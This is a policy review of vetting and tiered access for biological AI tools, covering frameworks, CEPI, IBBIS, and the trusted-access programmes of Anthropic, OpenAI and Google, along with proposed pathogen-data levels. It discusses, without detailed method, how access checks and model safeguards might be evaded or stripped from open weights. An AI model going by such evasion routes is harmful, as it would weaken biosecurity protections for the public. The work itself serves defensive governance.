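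The host checks identity more closely, by phone, video call or government identification, for users who need "a reason to access the tool". It also looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications, conference talks or a company whose work fits the tool. Users should also have completed any available training module on preventing misuse. Most of these checks concern who the applicant is, and the host may never test the stated reason.

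The host properly scrutinizes a user's purpose only when the user wants the full version of a level 4 tool. It then verifies the project plans, for example by checking grant documents, confirming that the user's institution supports or oversees the work, or contacting a colleague who knows about it.

Even these checks are lighter than those some DNA companies make. When a customer orders a sequence that resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, the company often asks for documents about the customer's institution and a signature from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello justify the difference by pointing out that a model supplies only information, and its user still has to obtain the physical material. They would add oversight for a tool connected to laboratory robots.

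Users remain bound by conditions after they gain access. A level 2 licence should allow sharing only with other identifiable, legitimate users. A licence for levels 3 and 4 should forbid sharing, and preferably require a real signature instead of a click on "I agree". Several people consulted said that even simple monitoring of API users, such as counting each account's requests, would help, and a few suggested involving law enforcement where warranted. Many of the more sophisticated methods still need development.

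### A gene-therapy model under the framework

The level 3 example is a model that designs variants of a virus doctors commonly use to carry gene therapy into a patient's cells. Existing immunity to the virus can prevent the treatment from working, but it won't block these variants. This could help many patients, but the ability to get past immunity would be alarming in a harmful virus, so the model isn't in the lowest levels. It probably won't work for other viruses, which is presumably why it isn't in the highest.

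A hospital team that wants a few dozen candidate designs can use the API. A team member registers with a hospital email address, the host's software checks the address, and the host confirms that the hospital has a legitimate interest in such tools. Nobody has to show a passport or a project plan. A three-person start-up unknown to the host can get the same access if its website or explanation is convincing. If the start-up then sends thousands of requests, the host can ask further questions.

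A university group wants the weights so it can alter the model and study how it works. The host speaks to the lead scientist by video or checks a government identity document. It then looks at the group's publications and asks for proof of training, if a suitable course exists. The group signs a licence that bars it from passing the model on. It doesn't need to show a grant or have a colleague confirm the project, since those checks belong to level 4. If the group only wanted to train the model further on its own data, an API that allowed fine-tuning might be enough.

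A scientist who wants to reproduce the published results could also qualify for the weights. Carter and Butchello want hosts to accept peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible.

The model might move to level 4 if the developer later extended it to many other viruses. New applicants for the weights would then need a specific, verified project, and API users would face the checks previously required for the weights. The university group would still have the old version.

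### Evidence from six organisations

Carter and Butchello built the framework mainly from interviews. They began with six case studies, speaking to developers and funders that had set up or considered managed access. They then interviewed 15 other people and discussed a full draft at a virtual workshop on 24 September 2025. More than 30 experts contributed in total, though the two authors alone are responsible for the recommendations.

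Three of the six organisations were still designing their systems. A fourth, a small foundation that shares datasets, already controlled access, but mainly so that the scientists who supplied the data could publish first. It had worked mostly with people it knew and hadn't needed formal checks. The other two were US national laboratories. One published some of its biodefence tools, planned to share others with vetted collaborators, and let outsiders use its most sensitive systems only in person and under supervision. The other had a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States and never handed it over. Instead, it ran the scenarios that government agencies requested and briefed them on the results.

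The national laboratories had the computers, lawyers and staff to manage access, but the smaller organisations worried about hosting bills, legal fees and the time needed to check each applicant. Most of the six had judged their biosecurity risks case by case, with little guidance, and several wanted standard licences they could reuse. Journals were another common problem. Many require authors to release their data and tools, which left the laboratory with the epidemic model very few places to publish.

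These interviews provide useful evidence about the cost and practicality of vetting but much less about whether it works, because none of the case studies tested whether the checks would catch someone with harmful intentions.

### Know your scientist

Feldman and colleagues would have the institutions that employ researchers do much of the vetting. Their February 2026 proposal borrows from "know your customer" rules, which require banks to identify their clients and watch for suspicious transactions. Unlike the NTI levels, its three tiers are layers of protection that apply to every user, although a host would set stricter requirements for a riskier model.

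In the first tier, a researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the person's identity and role and vouches for the intended use. The tool's host decides which institutions to trust, based on factors such as whether they have a biosafety committee and their record of following rules. The host and the institution both refuse anyone convicted under biological weapons laws or named on certain US government lists, including those of sanctioned people and terrorist organisations. An independent researcher needs an institution to sponsor them and take responsibility.

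The second tier screens what the model produces. Suppose two users receive designs resembling viral proteins. One has declared a vaccine project, so a reviewer confirms that the designs fit it and lets the work continue. The other claimed to be studying mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, so the reviewer can hold back the designs and investigate. Under the proposal, the software would prompt a human review instead of imposing penalties automatically, because it will make mistakes.

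The third tier looks for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated flags or activity that gradually departs from the declared project. It is meant to catch people whose individual requests all look acceptable. Again, only a person can decide to suspend an account.

A user who lies or evades the safeguards loses access, and an institution that keeps vouching for such users can lose access for all its staff. Hosts would share a list of exclusions so that an excluded user couldn't move to another host.

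Feldman and colleagues say hosts could start immediately by changing their terms of service. They compare their scheme to the Federal Select Agent Program, in which the US government decides who is legally barred from handling certain pathogens, while registered laboratories control access from day to day. American funding agencies could later make such checks a condition of grants. The July 2026 US policy on high-risk research didn't add that condition, since it doesn't cover most purely computational work. For the most dangerous models, Feldman and colleagues suggest the federal government might eventually vet researchers itself.

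### Where the comparison with banks holds

A tool's host often can't tell from one design whether a user plans to cause harm, just as a bank often can't tell from one payment whether a customer is laundering money. In both cases, it helps to know who the person is and what they normally do. Banking also suggests that a system can check identities and still serve enormous numbers of people. Feldman and colleagues think researchers would find a single application through their employer a small burden compared with the approvals they already need for laboratory work and grants.

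The legal basis for vetting customers is very different in banking, however. Egan and Heim (2023) explain in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that American banks check their customers because legislation requires it. The law also requires them to identify who really owns a client company. Internationally, the Egmont Group lets 166 national financial intelligence units share information. An organization hosting biological AI tools and acting alone would have only its contract with the user and whatever other hosts chose to tell it.

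This weakens one of the replies that Feldman and colleagues give to their critics. They concede that a state could set up a front institution to obtain access, but point out that banks have learned to find criminals behind complicated ownership structures. Banks do so with legal powers and official intelligence that a university laboratory hosting a protein model doesn't have. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises a RAND report, expects less of access controls, saying they might stop individuals with few resources but that states and other well-resourced groups might get around them. It does support sharing information. Someone who tries several models and DNA suppliers may look harmless to each one and suspicious only to an organisation that sees all the activity.

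A bigger problem is that a scientist refused by every host can still download an open model, whereas a customer refused by every bank has trouble moving large sums. Feldman and colleagues say that their scheme doesn't work for open-source tools. Most of the tools that the Global Risk Index rated as having high misuse potential were already fully open, so the scheme would mainly protect future models and those that companies have kept on their own servers.

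The banks' record also doesn't suggest that vetting catches nearly everyone. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) cites an estimate by United Nations officials that money laundering amounts to 2.1–4% of the world economy. Criminals adapt to the controls, and laundering can stay hidden for a long time because it has no direct victim to complain. It might be far more common without the rules, so the estimate doesn't show that they are useless. But a financial system can survive many missed cases, while a single one in biology could conceivably start a pandemic. Hosts would also have far fewer known offenders to learn from when working out what suspicious behaviour looks like.

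The comparison supports vetting as a way to deter careless or poorly resourced people and to trace misuse afterwards. It gives much less reason to rely on vetting alone for a tool that could enable a catastrophe. Someone employed at a respected laboratory could pass every identity check, and Feldman and colleagues admit that slow, careful misuse by such a person would be hard to detect.

### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

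CEPI, the vaccine funder, is trying to write rules for access to its Pandemic Preparedness Engine before the system exists. The Engine is meant to help scientists develop a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new viral threat. *How AI is reshaping global preparedness for infectious disease* (Thomsen and Hatchett, 2026) describes a platform whose AI agents would combine information from every stage of the work, from tracking an outbreak to designing the vaccine and seeking its approval. CEPI leads the project with the University of Chicago and the European Vaccine Hub. The partners launched the project at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 and plan to run the platform through a network of computing centres in different countries.

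The users of CEPI's platform will include researchers, public health officials, vaccine manufacturers and the people who supply its data and tools. CEPI intends to vet users more strictly for riskier data and tools. The same checks will protect patients' genomes, clinical records and companies' proprietary designs. This makes vetting more practical, because people with the widest access will need contracts with CEPI anyway, and those contracts can include biosecurity conditions. CEPI also plans other protections, including an AI agent that monitors the platform for signs of misuse.

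CEPI wants to define clear, objective criteria in advance for deciding whom to trust across so many countries. At a workshop it held in Nairobi in March 2026 with the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa, participants said that decisions about trusted users and institutions should depend on context, and that the bodies overseeing them should be representative and transparent. These aims can conflict. Requiring a certain number of publications, for example, is objective but could exclude a capable public health laboratory that rarely publishes. Letting staff make exceptions may admit the laboratory, but it will make decisions harder for the next applicant to predict or challenge.

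CEPI can also influence tools it funds but doesn't host. In its *AI tool risk identification* form (February 2026), applicants for funding must score how much their tool could help an expert cause harm, how far it lowers the barrier for a non-expert, how independently it operates, and how its benefits compare with its risks. Anyone who plans a fully open-source release has to justify it. CEPI may demand an outside evaluation or managed access for a tool whose risk is high or uncertain. However, applicants score their own tools, and the form sets no total at which CEPI must refuse.

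CEPI's *Securing The Pandemic Preparedness Engine* says the organisation is designing the access rules with Sentinel Bio, a philanthropy that also funded the NTI framework. Sarah Carter, the framework's lead author, advises CEPI on biosecurity and co-wrote CEPI's account of the plan. CEPI's adoption of tiered access is therefore a test of the NTI approach, but not an independent endorsement, because some of the same people are behind both. The test has hardly begun because technical work on the Engine is only starting.

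### Sensitive study data at IBBIS

A smaller scheme is further along. Microsoft scientists and their partners found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins in ways that DNA companies' screening software missed, and they helped distribute a fix before publishing. They still had to decide what to do with the data and code, which other scientists would need to check and extend the study but which might also help an attacker.

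Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the company's arrangement with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, to manage access to material in several tiers of potential hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved users sign agreements that include a duty of confidentiality.

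IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme permanently. The journal *Science* accepted these terms and published the study in October 2025. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information.

This shows that a top journal can publish a paper even when some of its material is restricted. It is weaker evidence for vetting the users of a popular design tool. The data interest a fairly small group of specialists, so a committee can read each request, but a tool with tens of thousands of users would need much faster decisions. Microsoft also does not say in its account what evidence would justify declassification.

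### Who would pay for the checks

Many biological AI tools come from academic laboratories that could not run a system for vetting users. Carter and colleagues found that these laboratories get little or no money to maintain a finished project. If they offer a model through an API, they have to pay for the computers that run it, and the bill rises as more people use the tool. Publishing everything costs them much less and keeps the tool available after the student who built it has left.

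Carter and Butchello largely accept this objection. A registration page for a level 2 tool might be affordable, but even that could lapse at an institution with high staff turnover, and levels 3 and 4 need continuing support. They propose shared platforms that would host many tools, check users and provide standard licences. Funders would pay for new platforms where necessary and offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly. A good platform could also attract users by making tools easier to run and compare.

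Parts of a vetting system already exist. Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, lets developers require users to register and accept a licence. Several companies offer biological tools through simple interfaces, though they built these services to make money, not to reduce biosecurity risks. A large funder can go further, and CEPI has pledges of up to US$240 million from Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom towards its 2027–2031 strategy (CEPI, 2026).

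Even a well-funded platform would need an operator that scientists trust. American national laboratories have the necessary computers and experience, but some foreign scientists might not want to depend on the US government. One interviewee told Carter and Butchello that scientists might also hesitate to identify themselves, fearing that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. The cost objection is a good argument against making every laboratory run its own checks, but a weaker one against vetting itself if someone creates a platform that users trust.

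### Whether the checks favour famous institutions

Carter and Butchello report that tests of legitimacy often favour established, wealthy institutions, particularly over those in the Global South. A professor at a well-known university can pass most of the proposed checks in minutes, while a good scientist at a new institute in a poorer country may have no familiar employer, few publications and no large grant. Carter and Butchello's remedies include accepting different kinds of evidence and keeping access free or cheap. One interviewee also wanted a person, not only software, to consider each case.

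The know-your-customer proposal is more open to this criticism. Feldman and colleagues suggest that hosts could consider whether an institution receives US federal funding under established oversight or already has a relationship with the host, and both criteria would favour insiders. The proposal's exclusion lists come from US government departments, and hosts in other countries may not want to adopt them.

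Sponsorship gives outsiders access, but only if they know someone at a trusted institution who will accept the blame if something goes wrong. Feldman and colleagues treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as another sign of risk. This seems unfair, since an institution might refuse only because it has never met the applicant or doesn't want the paperwork. They also leave appeals and decision deadlines to each host. Without both, a wrongly rejected scientist could wait indefinitely and never find out what to change.

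API access reduces the harm from a bad vetting test, since the NTI framework lets anyone use level 2 tools through an API and requires only basic checks for level 3 users. The bias would remain most serious for level 4 tools, which may include some of the most useful ones in an outbreak, when a laboratory near the source could need access within days.

### Whether science can do without open code

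Computational biologists commonly expect one another to publish their code. Publishing it lets reviewers find mistakes and other laboratories build on the work, and many journals and funders require it. In 2024, *Nature* published the paper on AlphaFold 3 without requiring Google DeepMind to release the code. Carter and colleagues describe the backlash against the journal and Google DeepMind, which then promised to release the code and weights.

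The episode shows how strong the norm of openness is, but it still ended in tiered access. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 through Google DeepMind's server, but only people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. Commercial interests as well as security may explain this arrangement. Attitudes to openness also vary within biology. Drug companies have long guarded their methods, and some academics delay releasing a tool until they have finished their own experiments with it.

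Supporters of managed access reply that most of the scientific purposes of openness don't require releasing everything to everyone. Reviewers can often judge a new method from the code alone, and can get the weights under agreed conditions if they need them. The IBBIS arrangement is a precedent for journals. One participant in the NTI project suggested that journals should create or support platforms for the tools they publish.

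Publishing a model's code while withholding its weights works better for some models than for others. Carter and Butchello point out that a developer can publish the code and training data and still limit access if few people could afford the computing needed to train the model. Withholding the weights of a small model offers no such protection if its training data is public.

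## Vetted access as AI companies and Britain now run it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, so they can block risky biology requests from the public and allow them from users they have checked. All three now give trusted users special access for biology, and Britain is founding a laboratory that will get much of its AI through such access.

### Anthropic's two versions of one model

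Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit its work in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and only organisations Anthropic has vetted can use it. Biologists who want access apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and security specialists have a separate scheme.

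Anthropic split access in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. At first, Fable 5 blocked almost every biology question, including harmless ones, because the company's tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check users' requests and the model's answers for risky biology. When a classifier flags something, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities.

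In August Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Patients could ask about their lab results without being switched to that model. The classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with a margin of very likely harmless requests. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

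A better classifier probably can't close that gap. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. Someone with bad intentions can describe such tasks in the same words a pharmacologist would use.

Verified life scientists get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic calls "more permissive for biology-related work", so some restrictions remain. The less powerful models are worth including, since Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 82.6% on Anthropic's test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, close to the 85.1% that Mythos 5.2 scored. The public seems to lose little outside the blocked areas, since Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a broader test of scientific work and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

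Anthropic developed its biology access programme with the US government, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company's page for Mythos 5.2 doesn't list the criteria for approval or give figures on applicants and refusals. Anthropic has also allowed for exemptions by project, telling applicants for its 2026 rare-disease grants that work likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for one.

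Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. A drug company may not want its unpublished designs on someone else's servers for a month. Anthropic is therefore preparing a system that keeps the data in the customer's own infrastructure and monitors them there automatically. Until that is ready, some cybersecurity customers can keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic retains no data, but the company mentions no such exception for biologists. Thirty days may also be too short to catch the slow misuse that worries Feldman and colleagues, unless Anthropic keeps suspicious material for longer.

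Users can lose access through no fault of their own. Anthropic once apologised to customers because Mythos 5 had become unavailable. It later announced that export controls on the model had ended and, with the US government's approval, restored access for some American organisations. Export controls can evidently interrupt access to a hosted model, though they do little about models that anyone can download.

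### OpenAI's several routes

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for research in biology, drug discovery and medicine, on 16 April 2026 as a preview for selected business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that customers had to be working to improve human health, doing legitimate life sciences research and maintaining strong security and governance controls. OpenAI ended the preview on 11 September and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

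Organisations that don't need Rosalind can apply to use OpenAI's mainline models for biology. The application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, asks for additional information about the organisation and its proposed uses. Selected institutions with OpenAI service agreements can also get a less restricted version of its services. Before granting this access, OpenAI considers factors including their biosafety and security controls. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

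OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* selects projects for their expected benefit. It offers researchers, public health teams and mission-driven organisations free use of the model for work such as tracking outbreaks, modelling how a disease spreads or developing a vaccine. Applicants who already have a suitable application must explain how it would make society more resilient and what support it needs. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI also promises to help launch the finished tools. A harmless project with no defensive value could presumably pass the ordinary checks for Rosalind and still not qualify for this programme.

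Customers reach Rosalind through OpenAI's servers, so the company can monitor requests and end access. Its September update said when new prices would take effect, but didn't give the number of applicants or refusals or any findings from the preview. The update doesn't show whether OpenAI widened access because the preview had gone safely or because the product was ready to sell.

### Google's partners

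In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it was making its models and agents available to "trusted partners" working to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. It had formed more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and researchers over the previous year, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). It is unclear from this figure how many others asked for access, or how many people at each partner can use the models.

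Trusted researchers are using Google's latest models to help design vaccines and other countermeasures, as The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* describes. Google's AlphaEvolve agent is also speeding up pathogen-sequencing algorithms. Separately, Google Cloud announced accelerated access for all 17 US National Laboratories, starting with AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that help scientists develop hypotheses.

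Google advertises access to newer or more specialised tools to its partners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI also advertise looser safeguards. A national laboratory is an obvious candidate for trust, but a small institute can learn little from the word "trust" about what it would have to show. Google says that for models such as Gemini it works out possible threats, tests the model, adds protections and then monitors it. It can close a partner's access to a model it hosts, but not to every science model, because some academics have already downloaded the weights of AlphaFold 3.

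### Which parts are tiered and which are phased

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get special access | Life science professionals, through verified organisations | Eligible organisations worldwide; biodefence projects can apply for free use | Trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners |
| What the company considers | Whether the organisation passes verification | Health purpose, legitimate research, security and governance; proposed uses for the mainline models | Whether it trusts the partner |
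| What approved users gain | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | GPT-Rosalind, or less restricted use of other services | New models and agents, including some specialised science tools |
| Monitoring | 30-day data retention by default for Mythos | Possible through OpenAI's servers | Part of the safety process for models such as Gemini |
| Withdrawal | Possible; customers temporarily lost Mythos 5 | Possible, because OpenAI hosts the model | Possible for hosted models, but not for downloaded weights |
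| Figures | None on the Mythos 5.2 page | None in the September update on Rosalind | More than 15 partnerships |
| Tiered features | Public and verified versions of one model | Public, mainline, special-access and Rosalind routes | Public and partner access |
| Steps towards phasing | Biology blocks narrowed after a new classifier passed checks | Preview, then wider availability | Wider access for partners |

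All three systems have tiers, which differ in which model people may use and how much it will help them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's levels depend partly on whether a user receives the full model or only API access, but nobody outside these companies receives the weights of Claude, GPT-Rosalind or Gemini.

Access has also widened in steps, but a phased regime needs conditions that are known in advance. The closest example is Anthropic's change to Fable 5 in August. Before introducing the new classifier, the company verified that it would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests. However, Anthropic did not announce what error rate the classifier had to achieve or what result would lead the company to restore the broader block, so an outside body could not have used the announcement to decide whether the next step was justified.

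### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain is creating an institution, the AI Biosecurity Lab, to use these models for defence. The government announced the lab in October 2026 and calls it the world's first organisation dedicated to AI biosecurity. According to the government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab will initially work on detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures.

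The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. It will work closely with the state, including the agencies for public health, animal and plant health, and defence science. In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Bloomberg's Reid (2026) sees the lab as part of a wider British strategy of building AI institutions outside existing government departments.

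The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million, largely in services. OpenAI will supply £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will supply up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research but has said only that it will "look to provide" trusted access to Gemini and its specialised science models. Basecamp Research, a British company, will contribute its own biological AI models and expertise. Another £65 million will go to disease surveillance and countermeasures, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

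The lab is independent of ministers but depends on its suppliers. If OpenAI and Anthropic provide everything they have offered, they will account for two-thirds of the lab's £300 million in announced support. The lab can spend each company's credits only on that company's models, at prices the company sets. It might hesitate to criticise a supplier whose model it needs for its next project. Philanthropic money, which the government hopes to attract, could reduce this dependence, and the lab could spend some of its public funding on other models.

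The government's description gives the lab no role in deciding who else may use a model, which is what the companies' vetting programmes do. The AI Security Institute, a separate body, tests the models for danger. Few institutions will have trusted access to models from several rival companies, so the lab could usefully report where their safeguards obstruct defensive research and where they seem too loose. It is unclear whether it will, because the government had published few details of how the lab would operate at the time of the announcement.

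### Why companies are well placed to run the checks

Companies can act much faster than governments. Rosalind went from a limited preview to worldwide availability in under five months. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block within about two months of launch, and had opened a route for professional biologists by the time it offered Mythos 5.2. During roughly the same period, American laboratories were waiting for their main funding agency to explain how it would apply the July policy on high-risk research. An international agreement would probably take even longer.

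Delay also harms biosecurity, because the people who would respond to an outbreak need good tools before it starts. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* presents trusted access as part of a plan to advance capability and safety together. Anthropic makes a related argument about its safeguards. It estimates that holding Fable 5 back until it had a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. Blocking nearly all biology at first let it release the model for other work and loosen the restriction later.

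The developer also knows its model better than anyone else. It can see which harmless requests a classifier blocks, change the training data and test the result. A government agency with a list of forbidden topics would struggle to tell educational questions from dual-use ones, and its list could be out of date when the next model appeared. Companies also see how approved customers use their models. A regulator that issued a licence and then relied on annual reports would miss much of this.

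These are good reasons for companies to operate the checks, but weaker reasons to let them alone decide what the checks should be, which banks aren't allowed to do.

### Objections to leaving the decision with them

The main objection is that access depends on private discretion. Reviewers must judge what counts as "legitimate" research, "strong" governance and a "trusted" partner, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about the same laboratory. Some of this discretion may be unavoidable, since a precise public checklist would also help an attacker prepare a convincing application. But a company could keep its fraud detection methods secret and still publish the kinds of evidence it accepts, its usual decision time and the proportion of applicants it refuses.

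The companies also have no common criteria. A vaccine group that Anthropic has verified has no assurance that OpenAI will accept it, and may have to explain itself again to Google. Honest applicants lose time repeating the process, and a dishonest one can try several companies in search of a lenient reviewer. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Axios in July that governments should establish a standards body for frontier AI.

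A scientist who is refused access may have no recourse. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 explains where to apply but includes no procedure for contesting a decision. The EU's AI Act gives providers a reason to refuse doubtful applicants but gives those applicants no right to use the models. Losing one supplier may be tolerable while others offer something similar, but it is more serious if one company's model is much better at a task that a laboratory urgently needs to do.

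Several of the clearest beneficiaries are in rich countries, including the US National Laboratories, the American organisations that regained Mythos 5, and Britain's new lab. OpenAI's decision to offer Rosalind worldwide, with free use for biodefence, is evidence against the charge that companies are deliberately keeping these tools in their home countries. But the company also requires strong security and governance controls, which could still add to the bias towards wealthy institutions that Carter and Butchello describe. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that users send and $40 per million that it generates, so laboratories need funding as well as approval to use it.

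Commercial interests make these judgements harder to trust. Anthropic has its own laboratory for physical biology experiments and plans early-stage drug work in areas that established companies find financially unattractive, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans*. A spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic has also bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio, reportedly for about $400 million in stock. Google launched its biosecurity initiative with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs. A small biotechnology firm applying for access may therefore have to describe its plans to a future competitor.

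A company that decides who gets access to its models has a conflict of interest even if it acts in good faith. It might be slow to approve a rival, but it also earns money from every customer it accepts, which could make it too lenient with a large drug company that has a weak case. Without figures on who applied and who was accepted, outsiders can't tell which pressure is stronger.

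## The case for restricting pathogen data, and the problem of copied models

Checks on users stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. Supporters of data controls therefore want to act before training, by restricting the small share of pathogen data from which a model could learn the most dangerous abilities. They would leave most models open.

### Why published models are hard to control

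A 2026 RAND study found that the safeguards built into open-weight models give little lasting protection once people have downloaded the weights. Many of these models also refuse fewer dangerous requests to begin with. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 general-purpose models on dangerous biology questions. The most cautious model refused almost all of them, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Testing before release is also inconsistent. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

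Biological AI tools have no built-in refusals to weaken, and other people can often rebuild them. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the computing needed to train one popular protein-folding tool cost about $10,000. Withholding the weights therefore does little to prevent copying if the code and data are public. The paper also notes that the developers of these tools are spread around the world, so many governments would have to coordinate their rules.

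Experimental data on pathogens are much harder to produce than a small model. In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu explained why she and her coauthors focused on data. Biologists depend so heavily on open models that she thinks controlling them would be nearly unworkable. But the experiments that reveal how a pathogen behaves require money, expertise and a laboratory, so someone without access to the results can't easily recreate them.

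### Five levels of data

Pannu's group proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the technical details, and *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the case to a wider scientific audience in *Science* in February 2026. The idea came out of a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the risks of recombinant DNA (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*). More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general, which is a weaker commitment than support for these five levels, although Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that they had endorsed a framework.

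The levels depend on what a model could learn from the data. Functional data record what an organism does, including how changes to its genetic sequence affect its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data are especially useful for building worrying capabilities, because sequence alone is a poor guide to how a virus will behave.

| Level | Data, in broad terms | Condition for access | Main technical controls |
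|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Registration as a legitimate user | Access logs, download limits and alerts for unusual activity |
| 2 | Data on the traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | As above, plus physical security keys, hidden identifying marks in the data and monitoring across institutions |
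| 3 | Data on the traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval for the particular use | As above, within a secure research environment |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance | As above, with stricter identity checks and records of where data came from |

The names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems don't correspond, so data at level 3 doesn't have to come from a level 3 laboratory.

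In a secure research environment, scientists bring their code to the data instead of downloading it. They work on isolated computers and take away only results that someone has checked. They could not take away the raw weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, since publishing those weights would defeat the purpose of restricting the data. The proposal therefore still requires some controls on models, but only on those trained on data from the upper levels.

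Some of the technical controls are not ready. Hidden marks may not survive editing, and alerts for unusual activity need a record of what normal activity looks like. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to keep sensitive data hidden throughout an analysis, even from the people who run the computers.

Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay at level 0 and that the strictest controls would affect a few dozen laboratories at most. She told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody has counted, and that private companies' work is especially hard to see. Her guess seems more reliable for the upper levels than for level 1, which includes new sequences from every virus that infects people, animals or plants. Public health laboratories routinely produce these sequences, and even a simple registration step would change how they share them.

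### Why the levels would cover only new data

Nobody can recall data that people have already copied. Restricting a dataset that has been online for years would inconvenience honest researchers without taking it away from anyone who already has a copy. With new data, a board can start with restrictions and lift them later, but it can't do the reverse. When the experts are unsure about a new dataset, this is a reason to start with the stricter option, provided that they review the decision later.

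The value of this approach depends on how much future data will add to what is already public. In *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, Aveggio, Carter and colleagues (2026) think a shortage of well-organised pathogen data may currently limit how much AI could help someone design a pathogen. They expect the risk to grow as better data become available. Pannu makes a similar prediction about automated laboratories, which could test biological systems far more systematically than people do now. If they are right, the most important datasets to restrict have not yet been created.

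### Who would set and revise the levels

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would turn the five broad levels into specific rules that name the virus families, types of data and quantities each level covers, and would revise those rules regularly as AI and laboratory methods changed.

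A scientist planning an experiment would classify the expected data before collecting them, ideally with a simple tool provided by the board. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board itself would review the most concerning experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also cover privately funded research, unlike most of the July 2026 US policy on high-risk research. If Congress were slow to act, a funding agency such as NIH could write a first version for its own grantees.

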